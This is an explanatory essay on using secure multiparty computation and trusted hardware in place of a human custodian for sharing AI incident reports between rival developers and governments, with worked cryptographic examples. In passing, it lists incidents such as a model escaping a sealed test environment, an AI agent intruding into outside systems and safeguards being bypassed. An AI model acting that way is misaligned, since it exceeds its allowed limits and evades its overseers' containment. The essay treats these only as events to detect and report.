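# Secure computation and trusted hardware as substitutes for a trusted human custodian

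## What a custodian of AI incident information does

A custodian of AI incident information is a trusted person or body that receives secret reports from several AI developers or governments, holds them, and releases only what the parties agreed to release. Secure computation methods do some of this work without a custodian. They compute a result from several parties' private data and reveal only the result. Some of these methods rely on mathematics, and others on trusted hardware, chips that keep data secret even from the machine's owner.

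In 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which made who or what could act as custodian a practical question. Neither government wants to show the other its raw data, and it is hard to name a go-between that both would trust with it.

The term "AI incident" has no settled definition. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, Karson and Koh define one as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, is compromised by an attacker, is misused or behaves unexpectedly, and so endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems such as a gradual decline in performance. Their examples include the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by a non-state group, and a compromised AI system that attacks critical infrastructure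 in several countries at once.

### Why rivals share and why they hold back

The most obvious reason to share incident information is that the same people can try to misuse several developers' models. A user whom one company bans for trying to build malware can open an account with another the same afternoon, and a trick that gets past one model's safeguards will often work on another's. Pooling reports can also reveal patterns. A company that sees three odd events in a week may dismiss them as noise, but it might not if it knew there had been fourteen across the industry.

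Governments have another reason, the fear of being misunderstood. Tsinghua CISS, a university security research centre in Beijing, has warned that the major powers trust each other so little that each side could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. A quick message saying that a system has malfunctioned and that its owner is shutting it down could prevent that, if the other side believes it.

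However, incident reports can reveal several kinds of secret. If a developer reports that its model escaped a sealed test environment, competitors learn that the model has that capability. If a report describes how someone defeated a safeguard, others can use the same method until the developer fixes the weakness. Lists of suspicious accounts and addresses reveal something about who the customers are. A report on an attempt to make a pathogen may contain the method.

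Companies also have legal and commercial worries. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, observes in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a regulator's penalty, a competitive disadvantage or a lawsuit.

Knowledge that seems purely protective can help a rival. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In a few instances, interpretability discoveries have inspired designs that are more efficient but no safer, and a developer short of advanced chips needs that efficiency. American officials once withheld electronic locks for nuclear weapons from Pakistan out of a similar worry. China has a similar concern. Two Chinese ministries have proposed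 export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), and depending on the final wording, these might cover a detailed technical report to a foreign body.

### The US-China incident channel

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a first official US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, which did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. The two governments discussed AI again at the Beijing summit in May 2026. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that September and then announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security.

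Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to it days later in Washington, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) cites statements from both sides. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical in wording, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council writes "AI".

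It is much less clear what the channel would carry. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026) added in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that outsiders did not know what sort of notice each side would give the other.

Bessent returned to the matter in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he confirmed the agreement on a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)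 reports that he told an interviewer after the subsequent Shenzhen summit that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. It does not explain how the incident channel would work.

According to EconoTimes, the plan would let either government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models. This helps when a government already knows it has a problem, but does little when each side holds half of the evidence and neither half looks alarming.

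Past crises also give some reason to doubt hotlines. Karson and Koh recall that calls on the Beijing-Washington line went unanswered after the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate defence line needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. They propose a voluntary, civilian channel that both sides use regularly, which would carry technical facts about incidents but exclude intelligence and arguments over blame. An alert that a computer releases by a fixed rule would at least not depend on an official deciding to answer the phone, though each side would still have to enter honest data and read the output.

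A custodian with an office and a staff would also meet political resistance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", a remark that Stan quotes. An international body holding American incident reports would be hard to reconcile with that position. A narrow computation, with an output that both governments specify beforehand, might be easier to accept.

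### Sharing among companies

The companies have gone further than the governments. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, and the Forum has since tried it out among six of them: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers flaws in models or their safeguards, threats such as known attackers and their methods, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Developers have most reason to hide much the same information, so the agreement also restricts how recipients may use it. A member can use it to improve its defences, for instance, or to design safety tests, but not to build a better product.

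The Frontier Model Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements in safety and security at member firms, but its brief gives no figures. The restriction on use is a promise between companies that can sue each other, and all six companies belong to American groups. The Forum hopes to bring in other developers and to explore sharing with governments. No Chinese developer takes part in the pilot, so it cannot combine evidence from the United States and China.

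The Forum's brief is also useful because it separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous and goes in every direction, and participants do it to learn and to prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the Forum for a workshop at the US standards institute, places the Forum outside mandatory reporting. The separation matters in practice because companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report, and because receiving reports does not give a body the staff to act on them.

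A custodian for rivals is mainly a form of information sharing. Its alerts look more like reports, but no law requires them, so Karson and Koh prefer the word "notification".

### Five developers in two countries

Suppose there are five AI developers, with A, B and C in one country and D and E in a rival country. Each keeps a private list of indicators, data items that point to a threat, such as an internet address, a file fingerprint or an account name. Each also keeps a weekly count of one agreed kind of incident, say an AI agent getting into an outside computer system without permission. An alert is due when their combined count for the week reaches 12.

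| Developer | Country | Incidents this week |
|---|---|---|
| A | First | 3 |
| B | First | 0 |
| C | First | 5 |
| D | Second | 2 |
| E | Second | 4 |
| Total | | 14 |

The alert is due, but nobody can tell. The first country's government could demand every file from its own developers and would still reach only 8, and the second country's government would reach only 6.

Each figure could also embarrass the developer it belongs to. C's 5 suggests that its controls are poor or that its model is unusually good at breaking into systems. B's 0 may mean that B is careful or that it isn't looking for incidents. Neither developer would want its rivals to find out which explanation is correct.

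### The seven jobs

Suppose the five hire a human custodian, perhaps a retired judge from a third country with a small technical staff. The custodian has seven jobs: to receive, hold, compare, judge, warn, disclose, and answer for mistakes.

When a report arrives, the custodian has to check that it came from C, that nobody changed it on the way, and that it is in the agreed form. The custodian then has to keep it from the other four developers, both governments, thieves and the custodian's own curious employees, possibly for years. Comparing the reports is the easiest of these tasks for a person with a calculator. The custodian adds 3, 0, 5, 2 and 4, checks the sum against 12, and looks for indicators that appear on more than one list.

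Judging the reports is harder. D may have counted one event twice. One badly configured program may have caused all five of C's incidents, and the custodian may have to call C to find out. One of A's three may be so serious that it would be absurd to wait for a total of 12. Deciding which reports are real and serious, and which to act on first, is called triage, and checking a total against an agreed threshold is only a small part of it.

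The custodian then issues a warning, which must quickly reach people who can act on it and contain no more than the parties agreed to share. For example, the custodian might report that the total has reached 12 without giving C's figure. More detailed disclosure comes later. E may need the technical record of C's incidents to check its own systems, and the custodian opens all or part of that record to the people the rules allow to see it.

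Last, the custodian answers for mistakes. If the alert was false and E took a product off the market for a week, or if C's records turn up in a newspaper, the parties will want an explanation and perhaps compensation. They can question, sue, or replace the judge.

### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Any competent custodian would already use three standard tools, and the methods that might replace the custodian use them too.

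Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. In the simplest form, the sender and receiver share one key. In public-key encryption, the receiver has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and a private key, which is the only key that can unscramble it. C can therefore send its count to the custodian without first meeting to agree on a secret. Good systems mix in new random numbers each time, so that two encryptions of "5" look unrelated and an eavesdropper cannot identify C's count by encrypting every likely number and looking for a match.

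A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If C hands over the hash of its incident log today and the log next year, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether C has edited the log in between. However, a hash has no key, so it hides only data that is hard to guess. A rival could uncover a hashed weekly count by hashing 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matches.

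A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. The signer uses a private key to compute a number from the message, usually from its hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that number. If C signs "5" and someone changes it to "2", the check fails. A signature does not show that the message is true. If C had seen nine incidents, its signature on "5" would still pass the check.

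These tools handle much of the receiving and holding, but not the comparing, because a custodian with five counts under ordinary encryption has to decrypt them before adding them up. From then on, the custodian can read the secrets, and so can anyone who bribes, hacks or threatens the custodian. For a file of this kind, that could well include an intelligence service.

Multiparty computation is meant to take over receiving, holding and comparing data. The developers' computers exchange messages that hide their inputs and jointly compute the result, so no single body ever has all five counts. Private set intersection is meant only for comparing. It finds the entries common to several private lists and hides the rest, which suits the indicators rather than the counts. An enclave is a part of a computer that the chip isolates and encrypts to keep out even the machine's operator. It is meant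 to receive, hold and compare data, and also to warn, since the program inside it can send an alert by a fixed rule. Disclosing sealed records requires extra mechanisms and rules about who may open them. People must still judge whether C's five incidents were real, and answer for the alert if they were not.

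## Stating exactly what a trusted party would compute

Before the five developers choose a method, they have to agree on what it should compute and who should learn the answer. Cryptographers settle this by imagining a perfect custodian, called the ideal trusted party. Nobody can bribe or hack it, it follows its instructions exactly, and it reveals nothing except the agreed result. A protocol (a fixed series of messages and calculations) is secure if an attacker can do no more harm than if everyone handed their data to that party instead.

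### Where the definition came from

In *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), Yao posed a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. He gave a solution and extended the question to any number of people who each hold a private number and want to compute a function of all the numbers. After the exchange, no participant should be able to guess the others' numbers any better than they could from their own number and the answer alone.

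Five years later, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson described the trusted party directly in *How to Play Any Mental Game*. Each player gives a secret input to an extra party, P, which runs an agreed program in private and announces the result. *How to Play Any Mental Game* then shows how the players can do without P for any program that runs in a feasible time, as long as the number of players who cheat stays within a limit.

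Neither paper contained a full definition of security. Canetti's (2000) *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* shows with a small example that requiring a correct answer and secret inputs is not enough. Two people each hold a bit, 0 or 1, and want to know whether their bits differ. The first sends her bit to the second, who announces the result. This reveals nothing that the answer would not have revealed anyway, and the answer is correct for whatever bit the second person claims to hold. Yet he can choose the answer, because he sees her bit before settling on his own. A similar flaw in the weekly alert would let E find out that the other four counts add up to 10, and then enter 1 to keep the total below 12.

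### The real world, the ideal world and the simulator

Canetti's definition avoids the list by comparing two worlds. In the real world, the developers run the protocol over a network, and an attacker controls some of them. The attacker sees everything those developers see and may dictate what they send. At the end, the honest developers write down their results, and the attacker writes down anything it has gathered.

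In the ideal world, the developers exchange no messages with each other. The attacker sees the inputs of the corrupt developers and may change them. Each developer then gives an input to the trusted party, which computes the result and gives each developer its share. The attacker learns only the corrupt developers' inputs and outputs.

The protocol is secure if, for every attacker in the real world, there is an attacker in the ideal world who achieves the same effect. Cryptographers call this second attacker the simulator. Suppose D follows the rules but records every message it receives. The simulator is a program that gets only D's own count, 2, and the answer, "alert", and has to produce a fake recording that nobody can tell from the real one. If it can, D's recording adds nothing useful about the other counts, because anyone who knew D's count and the answer could have made an equally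 good recording without seeing the messages.

If D also sends false messages, the simulator has to work out which count D's behaviour amounts to and hand that number to the trusted party. In symbols, a protocol π securely computes a function f if for every real attacker A there is a simulator S such that

IDEAL(f, S, x, z) ≈ REAL(π, A, x, z)

for all inputs x and anything the attacker already knows, z. Each side stands for the attacker's output together with the outputs of all the developers, so the comparison tests secrecy and correctness at once. The sign ≈ can mean that the two sides have exactly the same probabilities, that they differ by a tiny amount, or that no computer could tell them apart in a feasible time. The simulator must also run about as fast as the attacker. Otherwise a protocol could give away something that would take centuries to work out from the result, and still pass.

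The input z matters for an alert that runs every week because it includes whatever the attacker learned in earlier weeks. Canetti proved that secure protocols stay secure as parts of a larger system if they run one at a time. Lindell (2021) warns in *Secure Multiparty Computation* that this guarantee may fail when other protocols run at the same time. A stricter definition, universal composability, covers that case, but protocols that meet it are somewhat slower and need extra assumptions.

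### A specification for the weekly alert

Lindell points out that people who use such a protocol need not understand how it works. They can ask whether their system would be safe if an incorruptible party did the computing. Officials and lawyers could therefore negotiate over the trusted party's instructions and leave the cryptography to others. For the five developers, the instructions might read:

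1. Before the first week, A, B, C, D and E agree on what counts as an incident, when each week ends and the threshold of 12.
2. By the deadline, each developer privately sends the trusted party one whole number from 0 to 100, which it cannot change afterwards.
3. The trusted party replaces any missing or invalid number with 0 and tells all five whose number it replaced.
4. It adds the five numbers and checks whether the sum is at least 12.
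5. It sends all five developers the same answer, "alert" or "no alert", at the same moment.
6. It answers no other question about that week and erases the numbers.

The order of the steps prevents E's trick, since every number is submitted before any answer goes out. The developers could choose a different third rule, but if a missing number cancelled the run, any one of them could block an alert by staying silent. Under the third rule as written, silence has the same effect on the total as entering a false 0, which a developer could do anyway.

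### Curious, malicious and colluding developers

A semi-honest party follows the protocol but keeps everything it receives and tries to learn more from it. Goldreich and colleagues compare it to a voter who respects the result of an election but wants to find out who voted for whom. A malicious party may do anything, including sending false messages or stopping halfway. Lindell describes a third kind, the covert party, which will cheat if it expects to get away with it. Protocols against covert parties catch each attempt with a set probability, which helps only if a party would lose more by getting caught than it hopes to gain by cheating.

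The definition covers collusion because it assumes a single attacker who controls all the corrupt parties and pools what they know. It applies whether D and E made a private deal, had orders from their government or fell victim to the same hacker.

Semi-honest security protects against curiosity and accidental leaks. It is a weak basis for an alert between rival states, because each would have to believe that the other had not altered its software.

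### How many cheats a protocol can tolerate

Goldreich and colleagues proved that a protocol can compute any function securely against any number of semi-honest parties, assuming that trapdoor functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. Lindell summarises the limits for malicious parties, which come partly from the Goldreich paper and partly from other work. The table applies these limits to five developers.

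| Behaviour of corrupt developers | How many the protocol tolerates | Most out of five | What the honest developers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest | Any number | 4 | Secrecy and a correct result |
| Malicious | Fewer than a third | 1 | Secrecy, correctness, fairness and a guaranteed result |
| Malicious, with a broadcast channel | Fewer than half | 2 | Secrecy, correctness, fairness and a guaranteed result |
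| Malicious | Half or more | 4 | Secrecy and correctness, but the attacker may take the result and stop the run |

A broadcast channel guarantees that everyone receives the same message. Beaver showed in *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* that a protocol with such a channel can withstand any malicious minority without relying on unproven assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard. Fairness means that the corrupt parties get their result only if the honest ones do too. Cryptographers call the weaker guarantee in the last row "security with abort".

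Most of the strong guarantees need an honest majority, which developers split between two rival blocs cannot count on. Three of the five developers, A, B and C, answer to the same government, which could order them to cooperate against D and E. Recruiting more developers doesn't help, because one of the two blocs will always contain at least half of them.

The danger extends beyond fairness to privacy, because in the protocol that Goldreich and colleagues designed for malicious players, any group of more than half the players can reconstruct the others' private inputs. The protocol allows this so that an honest majority can finish the computation if a cheater quits. Here, it would let A, B and C learn D's input of 2 and E's input of 4. D and E would be safer with a protocol that keeps inputs private even if four developers are corrupt, although those developers could stop the run.

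Cramer, Damgård and Maurer (2000), in *General Secure Multi-party Computation from any Linear Secret-Sharing Scheme*, list the groups that might cheat together instead of limiting the number of cheaters. They show that, given suitable encryption, full security is possible if no two groups on the list together include everyone. With five parties, for example, the list could not contain both {A, B, C} and {D, E}. One of their examples involves two camps that distrust each other, but it assumes that at least a tenth of each camp stays honest. That is hard to assume when a government has power over all its developers.

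A neutral sixth participant with no incidents of its own would satisfy the condition, as long as it sided with neither bloc. But the construction requires that everyone outside a cheating group can recover that group's data, so the neutral participant could join one bloc and read the other's counts. Unlike a custodian, it would not hold the secrets by itself, but both blocs would still have to trust it.

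### Fairness between two blocs

When two parties exchange messages to compute a result, one usually learns it first and can then stop replying. Cleve proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips When Half the Processors are Faulty* (1986) that no protocol removes this problem in general.

Cleve considered two parties who toss a coin by exchanging messages over r rounds. At every point, each party has a fallback result, which it would announce if the other went silent. Before the first message, the two fallbacks are independent, so they match only by chance. By the end, they should nearly always match, so some message in between must influence its recipient's fallback. A cheating party can watch its own fallback and quit when that would push the other party's result the way it wants.

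If the two honest results agree with probability 1/2 + ε in a protocol of r rounds, one party can shift the probability of the other's result by at least ε/(4r + 1) just by quitting at the right time, without breaking any encryption. With perfect agreement and ten rounds, this minimum is about 1.2 percentage points. More rounds reduce it but never bring it to zero.

Cleve extended the proof to larger groups by dividing them into two halves and treating each half as one party, a division that already exists between rival blocs. With an incident alert, one bloc could learn the result and cut the connection before the other bloc learns it. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem*, note that the honest parties would at least detect who had stopped the run. The bloc that quit could still blame a network fault, and meanwhile only that bloc would have the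 warning.

*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that two parties can compute some useful functions with complete fairness, which researchers had for about twenty years thought Cleve's result ruled out. The paper's first protocol is completely fair for any yes-or-no question with a small number of possible inputs, if the question has no "embedded XOR". A question has an embedded XOR if there are two inputs for each party such that the answer flips whenever either party switches from one of its two inputs to the other. The alert has none, because a higher count from either bloc can turn "no alert" into "alert" but never the reverse.

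The protocol gives each party the answer in a round that depends on its own input. To apply it to the alert, each bloc adds up its counts and enters any sum above 12 as 12. A preparatory computation is followed by 14 rounds. The first bloc, with sum x, learns the answer in round x + 2, and the second bloc, with sum y, learns it in round 13 − y. Each bloc receives a blank in all other rounds, and neither knows the other's round. A, B and C have a sum of 8 and so learn the answer in round 10, while D and E have a sum of 6 and learn it in round 7.

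Suppose D and E learn "alert" in round 7 and quit in round 9. The first bloc has seen only blanks. It follows a fixed rule and assumes that the other side got its answer in the last completed round, round 8, which corresponds to a sum of 5. Since 8 + 5 is 13, the first bloc also concludes "alert". The rule works whenever D and E quit after learning the answer, because the first bloc's round comes later than theirs only when an alert is due. If they quit in round 4, they have learned nothing, and the first bloc proceeds as if they had entered 10. They could have entered 10 anyway, so they gain nothing by quitting. A matching rule protects D and E if the first bloc quits.

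This protocol has two parties, so each bloc must act as a single party. If B and C simply pool their figures first, the protocol does not hide A's count from them. It also needs more rounds as the range of possible inputs grows, but this is not an obstacle with 14. *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions* (Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, 2014) later established which yes-or-no questions two parties can compute fairly.

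Two blocs cannot fairly compute a published total, x + y. If they could, each could enter a random number, and whether the sum was odd or even would give them a fair coin toss, which Cleve ruled out. *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon and Katz, 2008) shows that two parties can get partial fairness when the range of totals is small, but this weaker guarantee still leaves a cheat some advantage.

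### False inputs

The ideal trusted party cannot check whether a count is true. Yao observed that no protocol can stop a participant from behaving as if they held a different number, and that a protocol can at most prevent them from cheating in other ways. Lindell gives the example of two people comparing salaries, where one can enter the highest possible figure and always appear to earn more. A protocol can require signed inputs, but this adds overhead, and a developer can still sign a false count.

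If C enters 0 instead of 5, the total falls from 14 to 9 and nobody gets an alert. Publishing the total would make this lie more rewarding. C would see 9, add back its own 5 and know that the true total was 14, while the other four believed it was 9. If the trusted party published only "no alert", C would know that the other four had at most 11 incidents combined, but not the exact number.

### What the answer itself reveals

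A secure protocol hides everything except the result, and the result may reveal a lot about the inputs. In Lindell's example, two people compute their average salary, and each can then work out the other's exact pay. Goldreich and colleagues likewise noted that when the result is a sum, colluders can always calculate everyone else's combined input.

The trusted party could publish either the total (14) or only the word "alert". What developers could work out by pooling their own counts depends on which it publishes and which developers take part.

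| Who pools their counts | Their sum | What a total of 14 reveals | What "alert" reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| D alone | 2 | The other four had 12 | The other four had at least 10 |
| D and E | 6 | A, B and C had 8 | A, B and C had at least 6 |
| A, B and C | 8 | D and E had 6 | D and E had at least 4 |
| B, C, D and E | 11 | A had 3 | A had at least 1 |

When B to E pool their counts, they can work out A's exact count from the total. The one-word answer usually reveals less. But if A had had no incidents, the answer would have been "no alert", and the four colluders, whose counts add up to 11, would have known that A's count was 0.

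The total is more useful to honest developers because they could see it climb from 4 to 11 over a month and start looking for a cause, while the yes-or-no answer would be "no alert" every week. For companies that already share reports, that may be worth the loss of secrecy. For rival blocs, the yes-or-no answer seems better, since it usually exposes less and can be completely fair.

The yes-or-no answer loses its advantage if anyone can ask again. The total of five whole numbers from 0 to 100 lies between 0 and 500, and nine yes-or-no questions with different thresholds are enough to find it exactly. Colluders could also keep the threshold at 12 and change their own inputs. If B to E enter numbers that add up to 9 and get "alert", A's number is at least 3. If they run the computation again with a sum of 8 and get "no alert", A's number is less than 4, so it must be 3.

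Each of those runs would be secure under Canetti's definition, because the trusted party would have given the same answers. The specification itself has to provide the protection, so it allows only one run a week, with a fixed threshold. It also needs a rule for changes in membership. If the trusted party published totals and A left the scheme, recalculating the same week without A would lower the total from 14 to 11, revealing to everyone that A's count was 3.

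## Computing a joint alert from secret shares

Several servers can jointly do the trusted party's work without exposing any developer's count to any of them. Each developer splits its count into random-looking pieces, called secret shares, and sends one to each server. The servers calculate with these shares and combine only their results, which reveals the answer.

### Adding the five counts

Suppose there are three servers, and all arithmetic is modulo 101, so the numbers start again at 0 after 100. To share its count of 5, C draws two random numbers from 0 to 100, say 90 and 33, and chooses a third so that all three add up to 5. The third share is 84, because 90 + 33 + 84 = 207, which is 5 more than twice 101. De Viti, Anand and colleagues call this additive secret sharing in *SoK* (2025), which surveys and tests such protocols.

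| Developer | Count | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 | Share for server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 47 | 88 | 70 |
| B | 0 | 19 | 62 | 20 |
| C | 5 | 90 | 33 | 84 |
| D | 2 | 8 | 55 | 40 |
| E | 4 | 71 | 26 | 8 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 14 | 33 | 62 | 20 |

Each server adds up its own column without messages from the other two. If the servers then publish 33, 62 and 20, anyone can add these to get 115, which is 14 modulo 101.

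Servers 1 and 2 cannot work out C's count even if they collude. They hold the shares 90 and 33, and each possible count from 0 to 100 matches exactly one value of the third share. These values are all equally likely, so no amount of computing power would reveal the count.

A real system would need a modulus above 500, the highest possible total. With a modulus of 101, a week with 101 incidents would look the same as a week with none.

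### Multiplying with a prepared triple

The servers may reveal only "alert" or "no alert" under the specification, so they must keep 33, 62 and 20 secret and check the total while it is still split into shares. To do this, they need to multiply secret numbers, which is harder than adding them. A product of two shared numbers includes terms such as server 1's share of the first times server 2's share of the second, which no server can calculate alone.

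The usual solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. Before the run, the servers obtain shares of three numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = ab. No server knows any of the three. To multiply the secret numbers x and y, the servers reveal only d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random because a and b are. The product is then

xy = de + d·b + e·a + c

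Since everyone knows d and e, each server can calculate its share of the right-hand side from its own shares of a, b and c. One server also adds de.

Suppose the developers wanted an alert only in weeks when both countries had incidents. The servers could multiply the countries' subtotals, 8 and 6, because the product is zero if either country had none. If a = 20 and b = 9, then c = 180, which is 79 modulo 101. The servers reveal d = −12 and e = −3, and the formula gives 36 − 108 − 60 + 79 = −53. This is 48 modulo 101, the product of 8 and 6.

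The servers can use each triple only once. If they used the same *a* to hide two secret numbers, anyone could subtract one revealed value from the other and learn the difference between those numbers.

Preparing triples takes most of the traffic. The servers can make them using oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver gets one of two messages and the sender does not find out which. According to *FESC* (2026), a design for running language models on private text, this method sends about 300 bytes per triple, or 8.4 gigabytes for the 27.9 million triples that one short text needs. A separate dealer who supplies the triples would cut that to 0.92 gigabytes.

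The dealer never receives the counts, but it knows a. If any one server sends it d, the dealer can add a and d to recover the secret x. Rival blocs would struggle to agree on such a dealer for the same reasons they struggle to agree on a custodian.

### Checking the total against 12

Comparison takes far more work than addition. None of the shares 33, 62 and 20 reveals on its own whether the secret number is above or below 12. For the comparison, the servers need its binary digits, which the shares also hide.

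In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe a method that they built for a Danish auction. Applied to the alert, it begins with the servers adding 500 to the hidden total. If the total is at least 12, the result is at least 512, and its binary digit worth 512 is 1. A total of 14 gives 514, so the digit is 1, while a total of 11 gives 511, so the digit is 0. The servers therefore need to read only one digit of a hidden number:

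1. They generate shares of the binary digits of a large random number r, which nobody knows.
2. They subtract r from the hidden number, add a constant to keep the result positive, and reveal it. Because r is so large, this tells them practically nothing about the total.
3. They add r back in binary, carrying from right to left as in school arithmetic. The digits of r are secret, so they need multiplications to find the carries.
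4. They reveal the one digit they want, and nothing else.

Each multiplication requires the servers to exchange messages and wait for replies. Bogetoft and colleagues needed fewer than 20 such rounds for 32-bit numbers, and fewer than 10 with a further trick. In general, according to *Sharing The Secret* (2026), the traffic grows in proportion to the numbers' bit length, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of that length.

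In *Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) list two decades of attempts to compare secret values in fewer rounds of communication, starting with a 2006 protocol that took 44. Their own protocol takes two rounds and ran up to 19.4 times as fast as existing software, but it relies on a dealer who colludes with nobody. They also note that preparing the random numbers for a comparison can take dozens of times as much work as the comparison itself.

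This matters when comparing millions of numbers, but the alert needs only one comparison a week. If a message and its reply take a fifth of a second between continents, 20 rounds take four seconds. The preparation would require roughly a hundred triples, or 30 kilobytes at the rate given in *FESC*. Even if protection against cheating made that a hundred times larger, it would be only 3 megabytes, so the blocs can do without a dealer.

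### Catching a server that cheats

In the protocol described so far, a dishonest server could change the answer. Suppose server 3 belongs to a government that does not want an alert this week. The server uses 15 instead of 20 as its share of the total. The total is now 9, so nobody gets a warning.

The SPDZ family of protocols prevents this with message authentication codes, which are tags calculated from a value and a secret key. The key, α, is split among the servers, so none of them knows it. For every secret x, the servers hold shares of both x and its tag, α·x. If α is 37, the tag for 14 is 37 × 14 = 518, or 13 modulo 101, while the tag for 9 would be 30. To hide its change, server 3 would have to add 17 to its share of the tag, a number it can calculate only if it knows α. With a modulus of 101, it could guess correctly about one time in a hundred. Real systems use numbers so large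 that a guess has almost no chance of success.

The servers can check a revealed number without revealing α. Each server multiplies its piece of α by the number and subtracts its share of the tag. The results add up to zero if the number is right. Before revealing its result, every server commits to it by handing over a sealed value that it can't change later, so the last to answer can't adjust its figure to fit. The alert never reveals the total, but the servers check the masked number in step 2, where server 3's change would show up.

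Tags add up just as counts do, so addition still needs no messages. But *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) points out that a valid tag does not make a wrong triple correct. The servers therefore open some of their triples at random, check that c equals ab, and discard those triples. De Viti and colleagues explain that the remaining triples are then very likely to be correct.

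### Garbled circuits for two parties

If each bloc acts as one party, the two blocs can instead use a garbled circuit, an older method that goes back to Yao. They write the calculation as a network of simple logic gates, such as AND (1 only if both inputs are 1) and XOR (1 if the inputs differ). One bloc, the garbler, generates two random labels for every wire in the network, one for 0 and one for 1. It then encrypts each gate so that a pair of input labels unlocks only the matching output label.

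The other bloc, the evaluator, receives the labels for the garbler's input and gets the labels for its own input by oblivious transfer, so the garbler doesn't learn which ones it took. The evaluator then works through the gates without knowing what any label means until it reaches the final label, which translates to "alert" or "no alert".

According to *Think Locally Before Computing Jointly* (2026), one widely used program sends 32 bytes per AND gate, nothing per XOR gate and 16 bytes for each bit of the evaluator's input. The oblivious transfers took 15 to 27 milliseconds in the paper's tests. Adding the two subtotals and checking the sum against 12 needs about 20 AND gates, so the whole alert would take less than a kilobyte of traffic.

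A dishonest garbler could encrypt a different calculation, such as one that never gives an alert. The usual defence is to make it produce many circuits and let the evaluator open a random selection. De Viti and colleagues say a very high level of assurance requires at least 40 circuits. That would be burdensome for a large calculation, but here the circuits total a few dozen kilobytes.

Garbled circuits need far fewer rounds of communication than secret sharing but send more data. When De Viti and colleagues ran 1,024 comparisons at once, garbled circuits were the fastest of the protocols that assume semi-honest servers and an honest majority. On a slow connection, however, garbled circuits took longer than a secret-sharing protocol that also guarded against malicious servers.

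Both methods now handle far larger jobs than the alert. In *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025) rewrote two common programs for a very fast local network, making garbled circuits about 4.5 times as fast and secret sharing about 10 times as fast. In *ORQ*, Baum and Buxbaum (2025) report sorting up to half a billion rows of secret-shared data.

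### The Danish sugar-beet auction

The first large practical use of multiparty computation took place in January 2008. Danish farmers held contracts to grow sugar beet for Danisco, the country's only beet processor. After the European Union cut its subsidies, many of these contracts needed to move to farms that could still make a profit. The obvious way to reallocate them was a national auction, with a single price at which supply equalled demand.

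It was hard to find an auctioneer that both the farmers and Danisco would accept. A bid shows how productive a farm is, and the farmers feared that Danisco would use this against them when it renegotiated their contracts. Danisco wouldn't accept an auction it had no role in running, partly because some contracts secured debts that farmers owed it. Hiring a consultancy to run the auction would have been expensive, and both sides would still have had to agree on its security rules.

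Instead, Danisco, the growers' association and the research team each ran a server. Each farmer's computer encrypted the bids so that each server could recover only its own shares of them. After the deadline, a representative of each organisation plugged in a USB stick with its secret key. The servers added up supply and demand at each of 4,000 possible prices, then found the price where the two met by repeatedly halving the range, which took about 12 comparisons. The auction ran on three laptops and had 1,229 bidders, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands.

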